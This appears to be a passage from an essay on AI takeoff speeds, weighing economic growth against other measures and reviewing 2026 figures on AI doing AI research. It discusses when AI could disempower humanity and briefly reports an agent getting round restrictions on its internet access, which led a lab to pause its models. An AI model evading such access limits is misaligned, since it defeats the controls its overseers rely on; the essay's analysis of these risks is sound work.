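Yudkowsky's discussion of cars shows how easily the two stalls are confused. He said that a car that handled 99% of road situations was almost worthless economically, which describes a capability stall. He then blamed society for not building new, fenced cities where such cars would work, as if the problem were a deployment stall. Driving would be easier in those cities, but building a city is a very expensive way to avoid the last 1%. A factory owner who bolts every part in place for a clumsy robot also pays to make the task easier, on a smaller scale.

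Christiano did think a fast takeoff very likely if people refused to use AI in AI research for reasons unrelated to its ability, and then changed their minds. This would be a capability overhang in the one field where using AI could produce better AI. Unlike a hospital that finally adopts a good diagnostic program, a laboratory that finally adopts a good AI researcher can use it to build better ones.

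Christiano and Yudkowsky tried to find a bet that would be settled before the end of the world, and considered Codex, OpenAI's early programming model. Christiano guessed that its value would soon reach something under $10 million a year and then double annually. Yudkowsky was willing to consider betting on almost anything else. Programming tools have since grown much faster than Christiano guessed. Anthropic's total revenue, which depends partly on such tools, rose about tenfold a year between 2023 and 2025. This growth counts against Christiano's guess, but it was spread over several years, so it isn't the sudden leap that Yudkowsky thought possible either. It does fit their shared expectation that AI would spread more easily where there were few rules.

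### Kokotajlo's case against using economic output

Daniel Kokotajlo argued in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020) that economic growth is the wrong thing to watch. He cares most about the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the danger from AI. Advances in AI could cause both faster growth and a point of no return, but the two might require different AI abilities and take different amounts of time to follow from them. He sees no good reason to expect both at the same time.

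Several of his scenarios depend on slow deployment. A government might hoard its best AI during a cold war. Firms might need years to design products and build factories, and an AI could win a political struggle before then. Cost could also slow deployment. A system that costs $1 million a day might be worth it to a political faction, but it couldn't replace millions of office workers.

Kokotajlo also offers a historical precedent. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the world's oceans, but growth in world output did not really pick up until around 1850. Someone who watched only output would have missed a decisive change in who held power. He concedes that the analogy is far from perfect and says he takes seriously an objection that Christiano raised to it.

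Growth figures can also mislead about how fast AI is advancing. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* divides the economy into a part that AI drives and everything else. Suppose AI's part starts at one unit out of 1,000 and grows tenfold every year, while the rest grows by 3%.

| Year | AI's part | Everything else | Growth in total output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 999 | |
| 1 | 10 | 1,029 | 4% |
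| 2 | 100 | 1,060 | 12% |
| 3 | 1,000 | 1,092 | 80% |
| 4 | 10,000 | 1,124 | 432% |

AI's part grows at a constant rate, but total output hardly changes for two years and then rises very fast. The first one-year doubling begins early in the third year, before output has doubled over any four-year period, so this is a fast takeoff by Christiano's test. A real economy would run short of workers, energy and machinery long before year 4. The example still shows that output can stay almost flat while AI improves rapidly, even without any regulation.

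Christiano told Kokotajlo that he still expected growth to speed up before the point of no return. He argued that firms would develop AI products much faster than they had developed earlier ones, so that each generation of AI could affect the economy before a much better one replaced it. This is plausible for software that runs on computers a firm already owns, but less so for a hospital, or for a factory that has to rebuild its production line.

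Davidson takes a middle position. He uses economic growth to measure AI's impact because it tends to accompany military power and technological progress, but he warns that growth may lag behind dangerous capabilities. He gives about a 15% chance that AI will be able to disempower humanity before it adds $3 trillion a year to the world economy. His estimate isn't higher because $3 trillion corresponds to automating only about 6% of cognitive tasks, and he expects AI to be able to do more than 60% of them before it could take over. Companies will also be trying hard to make money from AI in the meantime.

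Kokotajlo would rather judge takeoff by the conditions people face as the danger approaches: whether smaller failures give warning, how varied the AI systems are, how worried people are, how many projects are close to the lead, and how strange the world has become. These are closer to what he cares about, but they can't be read off a chart. A reply on the Effective Altruism Forum to *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* suggests watching share prices and forecasting platforms, which can move before output does. But share prices depend on what investors expect a company will be allowed to sell as well as on what its AI can do.

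His argument is strongest if the economy is in a capability stall, where AI is missing from most work because it can't do the work. Low growth is then a reasonable sign of limited ability, though it wouldn't reveal an AI that was bad at most jobs but unusually good at politics or war.

### AI research inside the laboratories

AI companies can use their own models for research without a licence, an insurer's approval or a new billing code. The people who build the system also decide whether to use it, and they gain directly if it works. Davidson therefore expects AI companies to use new capabilities in their research soon after they appear, even if the wider economy adopts them slowly. This makes AI laboratories a better place than hospitals to look for the start of takeoff.

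The companies' own figures for 2026 show use rising very quickly. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. In September Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, compared with less than 1% in February. The company acknowledges that its own models made these ratings.

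Neither figure measures how much faster research is going. Suppose researchers spend 30% of their time writing code and AI does 80% of that writing instantly. They save 24% of their time, so they can do about 32% more work (1/0.76). Time spent checking the code would reduce the gain, and better code or more ambitious experiments could increase it.

The 26% figure covers projects that Claude led under supervision, which is not the same as automating them. The figure therefore can't be put directly into Davidson's formula, which would imply that research was going between 1.35 and about 2.5 times as fast if Claude had fully automated 26% of research tasks. The rise from under 1% in six months may also partly reflect a threshold. Even if the model improved steadily, many projects could move from "assists" to "leads" within a few months, once supervisors no longer had to correct every step.

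Anthropic's figure of 26% for August 2026 does not show that Davidson's takeoff in AI research started then, even though it is above his 20% starting point. His percentages cover chip design as well as software, weight tasks by their value, and count a task only if AI could replace the people doing it. Anthropic's measure does none of this. Davidson's median for going from 20% to 100% of research tasks is five years, so counting from August 2026 would put full automation in 2031, but that starting date could be wrong by years.

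OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct the work and set priorities. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed a person to step in. No regulator required those interventions, so they are good evidence that the agents lacked some ability.

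Kirgis and colleagues (2026) found a similar limit in an outside test. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, they gave agents research questions from unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two cases are too few to estimate a success rate, but they suggest that writing working code and producing sound research are different abilities. A count of merged code measures only the first.

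Computing power is another limit. A thousand AI researchers can propose a thousand experiments, but they have to share the same chips to run them. Davidson's model accounts for this and for the time needed to upgrade chip factories. A shortage of chips would slow takeoff even if the AI were good at research.

Laboratories also have barriers. In September 2026 OpenAI said it would pause training and much other use of its most capable models after an agent got round restrictions on its internet access, the Press Trust of India reported. Although the company chose to pause, its decision resembles California's freeway order more than the warning-triangle rule, because the system's behaviour prompted it. If staff can't safely leave a model to work alone, it isn't yet able to do a researcher's whole job.

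### Whether progress needs wide deployment

Looking only at laboratories could also mislead, because if AI has to learn from real work, a deployment stall will eventually slow laboratory progress too. Davidson's model can't be used to test this, since it includes computing power and algorithms as inputs to progress but leaves out data and training environments. Someone who thinks experience in hospitals and offices is essential should expect a slower takeoff than the model predicts, even with the same chips and researchers.

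How much the need for real-world experience slows takeoff depends on which abilities require it. AI research produces much of its own feedback, because researchers can test whether a new training method lowers a model's error. An AI could therefore become very good at improving training methods while remaining a poor doctor. It might then use better methods to learn medicine from far fewer patients, or it might find that no method can replace years of seeing how patients fare. We can't tell from progress in programming so far which would happen.

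AI labs also depend on the wider economy for money. Larger training runs need more revenue or more investors, and investors eventually expect revenue. Programmers and office workers already pay for AI, and their spending can fund a model that later turns out to be good at medicine, so the money doesn't have to come from the sectors that resist AI. A deployment stall in hospitals would slow takeoff through lack of money only if there were too few other customers.

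Davidson suggests that a company short of computing power might choose to use its best AI for research instead of selling it, because a better model next year might be worth more than sales today. People outside the company would see slow adoption while AI was progressing fastest. Once the returns to research fell, the company would have a strong reason to sell its AI, and AI's impact could then rise very quickly.

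That rise would still be uneven. Davidson estimates that unlimited AI able to do all cognitive work, but with no additional machinery or buildings, would raise world output only about sixfold, though he calls such estimates wild guesses. Software can design a chip factory in an afternoon, for example, but somebody has to pour the concrete and install the machines. If robots still can't do that work, construction will take about as long as human builders need.
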